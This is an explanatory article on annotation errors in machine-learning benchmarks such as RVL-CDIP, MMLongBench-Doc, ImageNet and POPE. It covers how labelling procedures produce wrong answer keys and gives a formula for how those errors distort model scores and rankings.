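IAM is the standard collection of English handwriting. *CNN-BiLSTM model for English Handwriting Recognition* (2023) reports that some IAM transcriptions were partly wrong and others completely wrong, and it corrects the test set. The errors were found by checking the 7% of test lines where the paper's program made at least five character errors. A completely wrong transcription is usually not a reading mistake. *Boosting offline handwritten text recognition in historical documents with few labeled lines* (2020) shows a line from Ricordi, a historical collection, whose label doesn't correspond to the handwriting in the picture. The paper traces such cases to misalignment, in which pictures are paired with the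 wrong transcriptions. In other lines, the transcriber had added characters in brackets that are not on the page.

### Scanned documents

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes the largest audit of this kind. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies, which lawsuits made public. Models must classify each page as one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted.

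The review found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, counting pages that fit none of the 16 types (5.17%), pages that belong under another type (3.84%) and pages that fit two or more (1.49%). The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Volunteers moved 3,878 pages from letters to another type, 3,253 of them to memos.

Very few of these errors come from misreading, since anyone can see "TO" and "FROM" at the top of a memo. RVL-CDIP came without published definitions of its 16 document types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. They found that cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they had sampled and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so they counted cheques as budget documents. A cheque labelled "invoice" is an error only under that rule. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but they still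 disagreed on some pages.

The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. If 3.84% of test pages should have a different label, a model that classified every page correctly would score at most 96.2%. The best model must therefore have matched the wrong label on at least 2.6% of the pages. Larson and Leach explain that models learn these mistakes because the training pages contain them too.

In 2023, Larson and Leach estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 16,000 training pages. The full check of the training pages, counted the same way, later gave 8.97%. They suspect that people notice some errors only after seeing thousands of pages of one type. For example, press releases turned up under both "news article" and "presentation", and it took a long time to notice that most were under "presentation".

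### The wrong row, field or line

An annotator reading a value from a table has to find the right row and column, and can easily be off by one. Reading a line chart means matching a line to its name, following it to the right date and comparing its height with the scale. A mistake at any of these steps can give a real number from the document that answers a different question.

*DocVQA* (2020) describes a test with questions about scanned documents that used a second reader to catch mistakes by a single annotator. One person wrote questions and answers for a page, and another answered the same questions without seeing the first person's answers. If none of the answers matched, the researchers reviewed the question themselves.

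Other test sets have also needed corrections. OCRBench v2 tests how well models read text in images, and *PolyOCR-Venus* (September 2026) describes a corrected version, v2.1. The corrections cover errors such as mathematics questions with the wrong option in the answer key, forms with the values of two fields swapped, misread text and inconsistent currency symbols. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows examples of annotation errors in OmniDocBench, a set of 1,355 document pages. Neither paper gives an error rate.

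ChartLens-ChartQA is derived from ChartQA, the best-known test about charts. Its annotators marked the points on a chart that a reader needs to answer each question. *ChartREG++* (2026), which re-used the set, found marks on the wrong points of line charts. It also found questions about things that the chart doesn't show, such as one about the increase in Welsh GDP in 2019 for a chart that doesn't include Welsh GDP.

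ChartQA accepts any number within 5% of the answer key. If the true value is 50 and an annotator recorded 52, a model that answers 50 is still marked correct. But if the annotator read the wrong gridline and recorded 60, the same answer is marked wrong. A 5% margin would be far too loose for years, since if the recorded answer were 2018, it would accept any year within a century of it.

TextVQA asks questions about text in photographs. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 of its questions at random and found five faulty ones, so the share in the whole set is probably between 0.73% and 9.27%. All five faults were in the questions themselves. Some could be answered without reading any text, and others were too vague to have one clear answer. In a matching sample from GQA, a test about the contents of photographs, nine of 100 recorded answers were wrong. TextVQA collected ten answers for each question,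 which gives some protection against one annotator's mistake.

### The correction of MMLongBench-Doc

MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about 135 PDF files, which average 47.5 pages. A third of the questions need evidence from more than one page. About a fifth have no answer in the document, and a model gets the point only if it responds that there is no answer. In August 2026 Mingtian Zhang of PageIndex published a corrected version, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*. It gives the original entry and the correction for each change, and explains the reasoning for all but 13 of them.

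Zhang started with questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but got no points for, then checked whether the system or the answer key was right. This finds errors efficiently, but it favours errors that this system exposed. Zhang changed 106 entries.

| What was wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| The document gives a different answer from the key | 26 |
| The question has a fault, such as a wrong page or year | 19 |
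| The question has two reasonable readings, and the key fits only one | 19 |
| The key leaves out part of the answer, or an equally correct form of it | 16 |
| The key says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
| The PDF file is the wrong document | 10 |
| The key gives an answer that the document doesn't support | 2 |

In 42 of these entries (26, 14 and 2), the document contradicts the recorded answer. If Zhang is right about all of them, at least 3.9% of the original answers were wrong.

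Several of the mistakes came from misreading tables and charts. An annotator counted 17 entries in a table of 15 because some entries ran on to a second line. Others misread a chart by one gridline or copied a value from the row above or below. Zhang considers the wrong-row errors the hardest to notice because the resulting number is plausible. Some annotators read the number correctly and then misused it. One multiplied a percentage of internet users by the total number of people in a survey. Another calculated the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods between 2016 and 2017 as 60.3%, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%.

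Zhang rewrote the question in 38 cases. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but its report listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately. Zhang first specified "all debt plus all lease liabilities". This created a new ambiguity, because a note in the report mentioned another $41 million of short-term borrowings. The final wording names the balance sheet lines.

The answer key is inconsistent on questions about things that aren't there. Of the 287 questions that begin with "how many", the key gives 0 for 14 and "Not answerable" for 56 others, even though some of the questions are almost the same. For one brochure, it gives 0 for the number of dogs and cats on page 17 but "Not answerable" for a question about people with sunglasses on page 5. A model that always answers "none" or always declines to answer therefore loses points on some of these questions.

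Zhang reviewed all 208 remaining "Not answerable" entries and accepted "none" as well for 14 of them. "None" was allowed only if the source named in the question existed and a reader could confirm that the item was missing from it. For example, it is a valid answer to a question about bicycles in a street photograph that shows three cars, a truck and no bicycle, but not to a question about pages 200 to 205 of a shorter document, because those pages don't exist. One entry passed two rounds of review before an automatic check found that the supposedly empty set had one member.

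Zhang also replaced the string-matching rule, under which 1358000 did not match 1,358,000. An AI model now judges whether the whole reply means the same as the answer key. The model never sees the document, so it can't invent a new correct answer, but it also can't detect a key that is still wrong.

The same system scores higher on the new version than on the old, and the difference is largest on questions with list or free-text answers. Zhang warns against comparing the two scores and gives no before-and-after figures. Because the answers and the scoring changed together, readers can't tell from a higher score how much each change contributed.

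Zhang says the error rate of the whole set is unknown because nobody has checked a random sample. The 106 changes affect 9.8% of the questions, but this is not an error rate, because Zhang chose which questions to check and some changes fix the question or the file rather than the answer. Zhang also did not fully audit the questions that ask for a count or a list, which make up a third of the set. In about 95 of these, a capable system disagrees with the answer key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

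### Wrong answers and strict scoring

A test question about an airliner has the official answer "Airfrance", so a model that answers "Air France" is marked wrong even though it read the name correctly. Guanhua Ye and colleagues use this example in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (July 2026), which measures how often this happens. They tested six vision-language models on six sets of questions and collected about 37,000 answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. A language model then judged whether each answer meant the same as the official one. People checked 570 of these judgments and agreed with 97.6% of those that had accepted the model's answer.

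On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong, depending on which of the four openly available models gave them. It accepted 21% to 32% on TextVQA and 19% to 46% on DocVQA. Counting these answers as correct raised the models' scores by an average of 9.2 points on ST-VQA, 4.9 on TextVQA and 2.4 on DocVQA. The increase was close to zero on the machine-written half of ChartQA, where most answers are numbers, which can be written in only a few ways.

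The table shows the four models' official scores, followed by their scores after the correction.

| Model | ST-VQA | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3 → 91.8 | 82.7 → 87.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.8 → 85.6 | 84.3 → 89.4 | 93.8 → 96.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.6 → 82.4 | 76.6 → 82.8 | 87.4 → 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 70.2 → 78.7 | 84.0 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 94.8 |

Strict scoring lowers every model's score, so relaxing it hardly changes their order. On TextVQA, Llama was 1.3 points ahead of InternVL3, but with looser scoring it gained 3.4 points while InternVL3 gained 4.9, so InternVL3 moved just ahead. On DocVQA, Llama moved ahead of InternVL3, and the order on ST-VQA did not change.

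Small gaps between models are much less reliable. Qwen led Llama by 0.3 points on TextVQA, which most readers would have called a tie, but by 2.0 after the correction. Ye and colleagues compare the average correction with the smallest gap between neighbouring models, which was 1.4 points on ST-VQA, 0.3 on TextVQA and 0.5 on DocVQA. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the part of the correction that all models share doesn't change the gaps between them. The corrections differed between models by up to 3.3 points on ST-VQA, 2.7 on TextVQA and 1.5 on DocVQA, which is still more than the smallest gap on each test.

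Ye and colleagues recovered some of the lost points with simple text rules that accept more forms of the recorded answer, such as a number with or without its formatting. These rules raised scores by 1.06 points on average without changing the models' replies, while tidying the replies gained only 0.26. Much of the fault therefore lies in answer keys that list too few forms of the right answer. Together, the two steps recovered about a sixth of the answers that the judge had accepted, and most of the rest would need a method that can recognize paraphrases.

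The judge saw the question, the key and the reply, but not the picture, and it assumed that the key was right. The answers it rejected therefore include the models' mistakes and any correct answers that contradict a wrong key, so their number is a rough upper limit on the number of wrong keys. On a sample of 200 DocVQA questions, the judge rejected only two of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At most two of those keys are wrong, unless the judge erred or GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes as the annotators. On a sample of 500 ST-VQA questions, it rejected 71, and someone would have to look at the photographs to find out how many of those are the annotators' errors.

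## How one person's misreading becomes the answer key

The simplest way to make an answer key is to have one person read each image and keep whatever they write, as Yang and colleagues apparently did for their clock photographs. The key then has the same error rate as that person. Other benchmark builders combine several readings of each image, which removes many mistakes but few of those that most readers make in the same way.

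### Majority vote

Suppose three people read every image, each is wrong on 10% of images, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of images, and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so the majority answer is wrong on at most 2.8%. The true figure is lower because two wrong readers outvote the third only if they make the same mistake. If one swaps the hands of a clock and another gets the hour wrong, all three readings differ and there is no majority.

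In practice, readers tend to misread the same images, such as mirror-image photographs of clocks. Suppose 5% of images lead 80% of readers to the same wrong answer. Those images add 4 points to each reader's error rate, so if the average error rate stays at 10%, readers must be wrong on about 6.3% of the other images. At least two of the three readers are then wrong on 89.6% of the misleading images and about 1.1% of the rest, so the majority is wrong on about 5.6% of all images, twice the earlier figure.

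| Readers per image | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, 5% of images mislead 80% of readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| 21 | Under 0.001% | 5.0% |

If readers' errors are independent, adding readers soon makes the key almost perfect, but on the 5% of images that are misleading, it only makes a wrong majority more certain. Keeping only the images on which three readers agree would still leave about 3.2% of the remaining answers wrong, compared with 0.14% if the errors were independent.

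In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three paid workers each chose one of ten categories for every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Measured against the original labels, their three sets of answers were wrong on 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% of images. If the errors had been independent, two or more workers would have been wrong on 8.3% of images, and the majority answer could not have been wrong more often than that. It was wrong on 9.03%, so the errors were not independent. Even 8.3% is a high estimate for independent errors, because it counts the majority answer as wrong whenever two workers were wrong, even if they chose different categories.

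At least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of the images, fewer than the 44.2% expected if the workers had made errors independently. All three gave the same wrong answer on about 0.5% of images, although in some of these cases the workers may have been right and the original label wrong.

Shared errors can be far more common than this. In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer for 23% of the objects. The arms of a distant spiral galaxy can be too faint to show up in a photograph, so the galaxy looks like a smooth blob to every volunteer.

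### Giving careful annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careless reader as much as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an alternative method that estimates how often each observer is wrong, even when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene were concerned with errors in patient records.

The method gives each annotator a table, now usually called a confusion matrix. For every possible true answer, it lists how likely the annotator is to write each of the possible answers. A table for handwritten digits might show, for example, that one annotator writes 7 for 40% of the true 1s. The calculation runs as follows:

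1. Take the majority answer for each image as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional truth and fill in that annotator's table.
3. For each image, work out how likely each possible answer is, given what the annotators wrote and what their tables show.
4. Make the most likely answer the new provisional truth, and repeat from step 2 until the answers stop changing.

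Dawid and Skene's version keeps a probability for every possible answer at step 4. The simpler version keeps only the most likely answer, following *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021).

Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. One annotator, who is right 95% of the time, writes 1. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, write 7. If the digit is a 1, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is a 7, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The method records a 1, which is more than eight times as likely, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a 7.

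Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators make their mistakes independently, given the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the method's key assumption, and shared errors break it. If a handwritten 1 has a long upstroke and most annotators write 7, the method starts with 7 as the truth and counts each correct answer of 1 as an error.

In the earlier example, where 5% of images mislead 80% of readers, a large crowd agrees on the wrong answer for nearly all of those images. A reader who never makes a mistake disagrees with the crowd on 5% of the images. A reader who falls for every misleading image but gets the rest right never disagrees with the crowd, so the method gives this second reader more weight.

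The method is also limited because each annotator has one table for all images with the same true answer. The table can show that someone often reads 1 as 7, but not that this happens only when the 1 has an upstroke. Kamar and colleagues addressed this by linking annotators' mistakes to features of the image. They tested their models on 91,000 objects from Galaxy Zoo 2, with an average of 27 votes and 52 computer-measured features for each. When experts had supplied the right answers for some of the objects, the models that used the features recovered the reference answers more accurately. The expert answers are essential because a crowd that mistakes a 1 for a 7 votes much like a crowd looking at a real 7.

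### Discussing disagreements instead of voting

Annotators can also settle their differences by adjudication, as the labellers of TickTockVQA did. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared adjudication with a majority vote on the same photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors examine such photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Three retina specialists first graded the disease in each photograph independently as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed.

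Of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, the agreed grade differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113, or 6.2%. Adjudication raised the grade in 97 of these cases, so the differences came mostly from specialists overlooking signs of disease. According to the agreed grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had caught 74.4% to 82.1% of them, and their majority vote had caught 88.1%. The specialists agreed on the other 25 only after discussion.

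If the three specialists had missed cases independently, a majority would have missed about 13.3% of them, close to the actual 11.9%. The vote failed mainly because each specialist missed so many cases, and shared errors are not needed to explain it. But the study could not have counted errors that all three made. The specialists discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any diseased eye that all three graded as healthy would have stayed labeled healthy in the reference.

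Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' agreed grade on 193 images, and a retina specialist looked at each one to find the likely reason.

| Reason for the difference | Images |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, visible as a red dot) | 69 |
| Confusion between an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and a sign of disease | 39 |
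| Confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage | 30 |
| Different judgments of how extensive the damage was | 26 |
| Disagreement over whether a mark was a haemorrhage | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

In 33 of the 39 artifact cases, the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade, probably because they mistook a mark on the photograph for disease. A speck of dust on a camera lens appears in many of its photographs, so it can mislead graders repeatedly. The third row matters because, in an eye with no other damage, whether a lesion is a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage determines whether the disease is mild or moderate.

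During the discussions, the specialists found that the standard definitions left gray areas between grades, and they agreed on more precise boundaries. Some of the new grades therefore reflect a new rule rather than a corrected misreading, as with the cheques in Larson and Leach's audit of scanned documents.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of a grading program against both keys. Each score below is the probability that the program rates a random image with moderate or worse disease above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

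| Program | Majority vote as key | Adjudicated key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final version | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The majority key inflated the scores of the two weaker programs by 0.010 and 0.018, which made the final version's improvement look smaller than it was. The effect was stronger for mild or worse disease. Sharper images raised the score by less than 0.01 under the majority key, but by 0.032 (from 0.952 to 0.984) under the adjudicated key.

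A likely reason is that the majority key listed 58 of the 125 mild cases as having no disease. A microaneurysm could be smaller than one pixel in the original program's images, but it covered about seven pixels in the sharper ones. Under the majority key, a program that began to detect microaneurysms would have lost points for finding something the specialists had missed.

### Questions that suggest the answer

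Adding annotators helps little if the question pushes them towards a particular answer. ImageNet's builders typed the name of a category into search engines and used that name as the proposed label for every image returned. They then showed paid workers a description of the category and a grid of the images, and asked them to select every image that contained the object. An image entered the collection if a large enough majority selected it. Workers could reject the proposed label but could not suggest another, and they didn't know what the other categories were.

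ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. If a search for "Norwich terrier" returns a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, a worker sees a small brown dog that fits the description and selects it, and so do the other workers. Similarly, someone checking a clock labelled 11:57 already expects to see that time.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how well ImageNet's original question, whether an image contains a given object, filters out wrong labels. For each of 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, they collected about 14 possible labels, made up of the ImageNet label and guesses from ten recognition models. Workers then answered the question separately for each label.

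For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label, and for more than 70%, they accepted one at least half as often. Some of these answers were reasonable, since more than a fifth of the images showed objects from two or more categories. But even when workers saw only one object in an image, they often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten.

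In the second stage, Tsipras and colleagues showed new workers the most popular labels for each image side by side and asked them to choose one label for each object and identify the main object. These workers chose far fewer labels. The images and the pool of labels were the same, so much of the earlier confusion came from how the question was asked.

The 40% figure shows that the workers' approval was weak evidence for a label. It is not an error rate for ImageNet, because workers may have accepted a wrong extra label for an image whose ImageNet label was right. The extra labels were models' best guesses, so they were harder to reject than random ones. Where workers could not tell two categories apart, the label depended on whether the search engine had returned the right photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found some pairs of categories that none of the models they tested could distinguish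 much better than chance. They suspect that the searches had mixed up the photographs and that the workers could not sort them out.

### Labels that a second benchmark reuses

Labelling is expensive, so researchers often build new benchmarks from existing labels, as they have done several times with ImageNet. Mistakes in those labels carry over, and a mistake that did little harm in the first benchmark can matter more in the second. The best-documented case is POPE, a widely used test of whether vision-language models "hallucinate" objects that aren't in a picture.

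POPE's answers come from COCO. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that, for each photograph, eight paid workers marked which kinds of object it contained. A kind of object counted as present if any one of the eight marked it. This rule is good at preventing omissions. If each worker independently overlooked a cup half the time, all eight would overlook it only about 0.4% of the time. But the rule also lets in false sightings. If each worker independently had a 2% chance of marking a cup that wasn't there, at least one of the eight would do so about 15% of the time.

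Later stages were supposed to remove the false sightings, but they relied on leading questions. The next eight workers had to mark every example of the object and could see where an earlier worker had found one. A single worker then outlined each example, but could instead report that there was none. Several others judged whether the outline fitted.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, turned these labels into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version of POPE has 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each. Three ask about objects that COCO lists for the photograph, so the answer is "yes". Three ask about objects that COCO doesn't list, so the answer is "no". There are three sets of "no" questions:

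- **random:** any objects that COCO doesn't list for the photograph
- **popular:** the objects most common in the whole collection, among those not listed for the photograph
- **adversarial:** the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse

Each set has 1,500 "no" questions, and the same 1,500 "yes" questions accompany all three, which makes 9,000 in total.

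If COCO's workers overlooked a person behind a window, POPE's recorded answer to "Is there a person in the image?" is "no". A model that sees the person and answers "yes" loses the point, and its answer counts as a hallucination. The reverse also happens when an annotator mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle. The recorded answer to the motorcycle question is then "yes", and a model that correctly answers "no" is counted as missing an object.

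For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on an answer to each question, with "ambiguous" as a third option.

| POPE's questions | Wrong answer in the key | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" questions | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" questions, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" questions, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" questions, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

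False sightings were much more common than omissions, as one might expect given that COCO needed only one worker to mark an object. About 140 of the 1,500 questions with the recorded answer "yes" asked about something that wasn't there. Workers had labelled parsley as broccoli, a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The objects they missed were usually small or partly hidden, such as chairs behind a tennis player or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

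Omissions were rarest among the random questions, because an object picked at random is seldom in the picture. The popular and adversarial questions ask about likelier objects, so they involve more objects that COCO's workers overlooked. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear, and COCO's workers had labeled these cases inconsistently.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 openly available models on both versions of the benchmark. On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B's count rose from 60 to 111. Some of its wrong answers, about objects such as parsley, had matched the annotators' mistakes and been scored as correct, so the original answer key missed nearly half of its hallucinations. On the adversarial questions,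 its count fell from 361 to 317 because some of the objects it had been marked wrong for reporting were in the images, or their presence was debatable.

The ranking changed considerably. POPE's main score, F1, combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that the model finds. The table shows seven of the 17 models, with scores averaged over the three question sets.

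| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | POPE rank and F1 | RePOPE rank and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1st (90.1) | 10th (91.3) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 2nd (90.0) | 3rd (94.1) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3rd (89.9) | 1st (94.2) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4th (89.7) | 12th (91.1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7th (89.3) | 16th (89.8) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12th (88.7) | 2nd (94.1) |
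| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14th (87.4) | 4th (92.9) |

The models that fell had answered "yes" most readily. The original key had too many "yes" answers, which favoured these models and penalised more cautious ones. InternVL2.5-78B was marked as missing 254 objects on POPE, but only 78 on the corrected version. In the other cases the object was absent or its presence was debatable.

Only 0.4 points separated the first four models in POPE's original ranking, so small changes could reorder them. InternVL2.5-78B's shift is harder to dismiss, because it went from 1.4 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.8 points ahead. Neuhaus and Hein do not show how much of this shift came from correcting answers and how much from removing ambiguous questions.

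In a second audit, in October 2026, Mohammad and Younis (*Shift-Reliance Alignment*) picked out the 340 POPE questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the answer key. They gave the photographs and questions to Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model that was not among the 30, without showing it the recorded answers. Its answers contradicted the key on 296 of the 340. A person checked a sample that included eight of the POPE errors and confirmed all eight. There are probably fewer than 296 separate mistakes, because each "yes" question appears three times among POPE's 9,000 questions.

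Mohammad and Younis estimate that 8.5% of POPE's answers are wrong, and say that nearly one question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. Most of the 8.5% is extrapolated from a random sample of 92 other questions, from POPE and similar tests, in which the auditor found five errors. Mohammad and Younis applied that rate to the 8,660 POPE questions the auditor had not checked. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 5% to 15%. Neuhaus and Hein's figures, averaged over all 9,000 questions, are 5.5% wrong and another 9% ambiguous. The two audits are compatible, but they use different boundaries between wrong and ambiguous. For example, Mohammad and Younis mention a dining table under plates, whose label could count as either.

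Some researchers have switched to the corrected answers. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, uses them for the COCO photographs. Neuhaus and Hein did not check POPE's questions about photographs from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. Other researchers still use POPE without mentioning the problem. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) describes each POPE item as an image, a question and a "ground-truth answer".

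## How wrong labels raise or lower a measured score

A model loses a point when it reads a mislabelled image correctly, and gains one when it makes the same mistake as the annotator. The effect on its score depends on how often each happens. In POPE, the same wrong labels held back InternVL2.5-78B, which ranked 12th, and helped InternVL2.5-26B, which ranked first.

### The distortion formula

Four numbers are enough to work out the effect:

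- **ε** (epsilon) is the share of test items with a wrong label.
- **g** is the model's accuracy on the items with a correct label.
- **b** is the model's true accuracy on the mislabelled items, going by what the images show.
- **c** is the share of the mislabelled items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

The correctly labelled items make up 1 − ε of the test, and they add (1 − ε)g to both the measured and the true accuracy. On the mislabelled items, the scoring program gives points for repeating the wrong label, when it should give them for reading the image correctly. So:

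- measured accuracy = (1 − ε)g + εc
- true accuracy = (1 − ε)g + εb
- distortion (measured minus true) = ε(c − b)

Suppose a clock test has 1,000 images and 50 wrong labels. On those 50, a model reads 40 clocks correctly, repeats the annotator's mistake on 3 and makes a different mistake on 7. It loses credit for the 40 correct readings and gets credit for the 3 repeated mistakes, so its score is 3.7 percentage points too low. The other 7 images don't affect the score, because the model's answers match neither the wrong labels nor the correct ones.

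A score is too high only if c is larger than b, that is, if the model repeats the annotators' mistakes more often than it reads the mislabeled images correctly. Since b and c both lie between 0 and 1, the measured score differs from the true score by at most ε. A model that reads every image correctly loses the full ε and scores 1 − ε.

A model that scores above 1 − ε must therefore be repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. The best model on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned tobacco-company pages, scores 98.8%. If 3.84% of the test pages have the wrong label, the model repeated that label on at least 69% of them and classified at most 31% correctly, so its score is at least 1.4 points too high.

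### How a worse model can come out ahead

Suppose 6% of the labels in a test are wrong and two models each have 95% accuracy on the rest. One model seldom makes the annotators' mistakes, while the other often does.

| | Careful model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled items (g) | 95% | 95% |
| Correct readings of mislabelled items (b) | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong labels repeated (c) | 5% | 60% |
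| Measured accuracy | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| True accuracy | 94.1% | 90.5% |

The imitator leads by 3.3 points on the leaderboard, but its true accuracy is 3.6 points lower than the other model's. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, one model's score can be too high by ε and the other's too low by ε, so the measured gap between them can be off by up to 2ε. With 6% wrong labels, only a lead of more than 12 points guarantees that the leading model is more accurate.

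Cormack and Kołcz (2009) describe the same problem for spam filters in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. The measured rate is lowest when all of the filter's mistakes fall on mislabelled messages, where they count as correct, and highest when none do. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it can appear better than the more accurate filter.

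These are extreme cases. Northcutt and colleagues measured b and c for 34 ImageNet models, using 1,428 images whose reviewers had agreed on a different label. These images were 2.94% of the ones they kept for scoring. The table shows four of the models and the distortion the formula gives for each.

| Model | Repeats the wrong label (c) | Gives the corrected label (b) | Distortion of the overall score |
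|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | −2.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | −1.8 points |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | −1.4 points |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | −1.4 points |

On the mislabelled images, all 34 models gave the corrected label far more often than the wrong one, so the original labels made all their scores too low. Correcting the labels nearly reversed the models' ranking on these images. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. But ResNet-18's 16-point advantage on these images adds only about half a point over the whole test, so the overall ranking hardly changed. The figures may favour some models, because the corrected labels were a model's suggestions that reviewers had accepted.

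In tests with more errors, model rankings can change much more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), a study of programs that translate questions into database queries, compared rankings on the same set of questions before and after correction and found only a weak correlation. These tests have no images, but wrong labels affect their scores in the same way.

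### When annotators make mistakes at random

Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions, and annotators make mistakes at random, regardless of what the image shows. A model then reads mislabelled images as well as any others, so g and b both equal its true accuracy, a. With only two possible answers, every mistake the model makes on a mislabelled item matches the key, so c = 1 − a. The formula becomes:

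measured accuracy = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

This example assumes a two-class benchmark whose label errors are independent of the models' errors. With 6% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89.6%, and one with 90% scores 85.2%. The better model stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4, which is 5 multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of wrong labels. If half the labels were wrong, every model would score 50%.

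Better models lose more. A model with a true accuracy of 70% loses 2.4 points, and one with 99% loses 5.9.

When a question has many possible answers, a model's mistake seldom matches the annotator's. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other answers, label errors multiply the gap between two models' scores by 1 − kε/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. This factor is 1 − 2ε for two answers and almost exactly 1 − ε for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With 6% wrong labels, a 5-point gap becomes 4.4 points in a yes-or-no test and 4.7 with 1,000 categories.

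The rule has an extra term for cases where some images are more likely than others to be mislabeled. If annotators make most of their mistakes on blurred images, and the model also does badly on those, its measured score drops less than the simple rule predicts.

Random labeling errors can change the order of two models if annotators confuse some categories more than others. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of handwritten 1s and 7s, and annotators record 20% of the 1s as 7s but never the reverse. Model A reads 95% of the 1s and 85% of the 7s correctly, so its true accuracy is 90%. Model B reads 82% of the 1s and 96% of the 7s correctly, so its true accuracy is 89%. Measured against the annotators' labels, A scores 81.0% and B scores 82.6%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes accuracy as a robust measure under errors that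 depend on the category. A perfect reader would still have the highest score here, 90%, but the two imperfect models are ranked in the wrong order.

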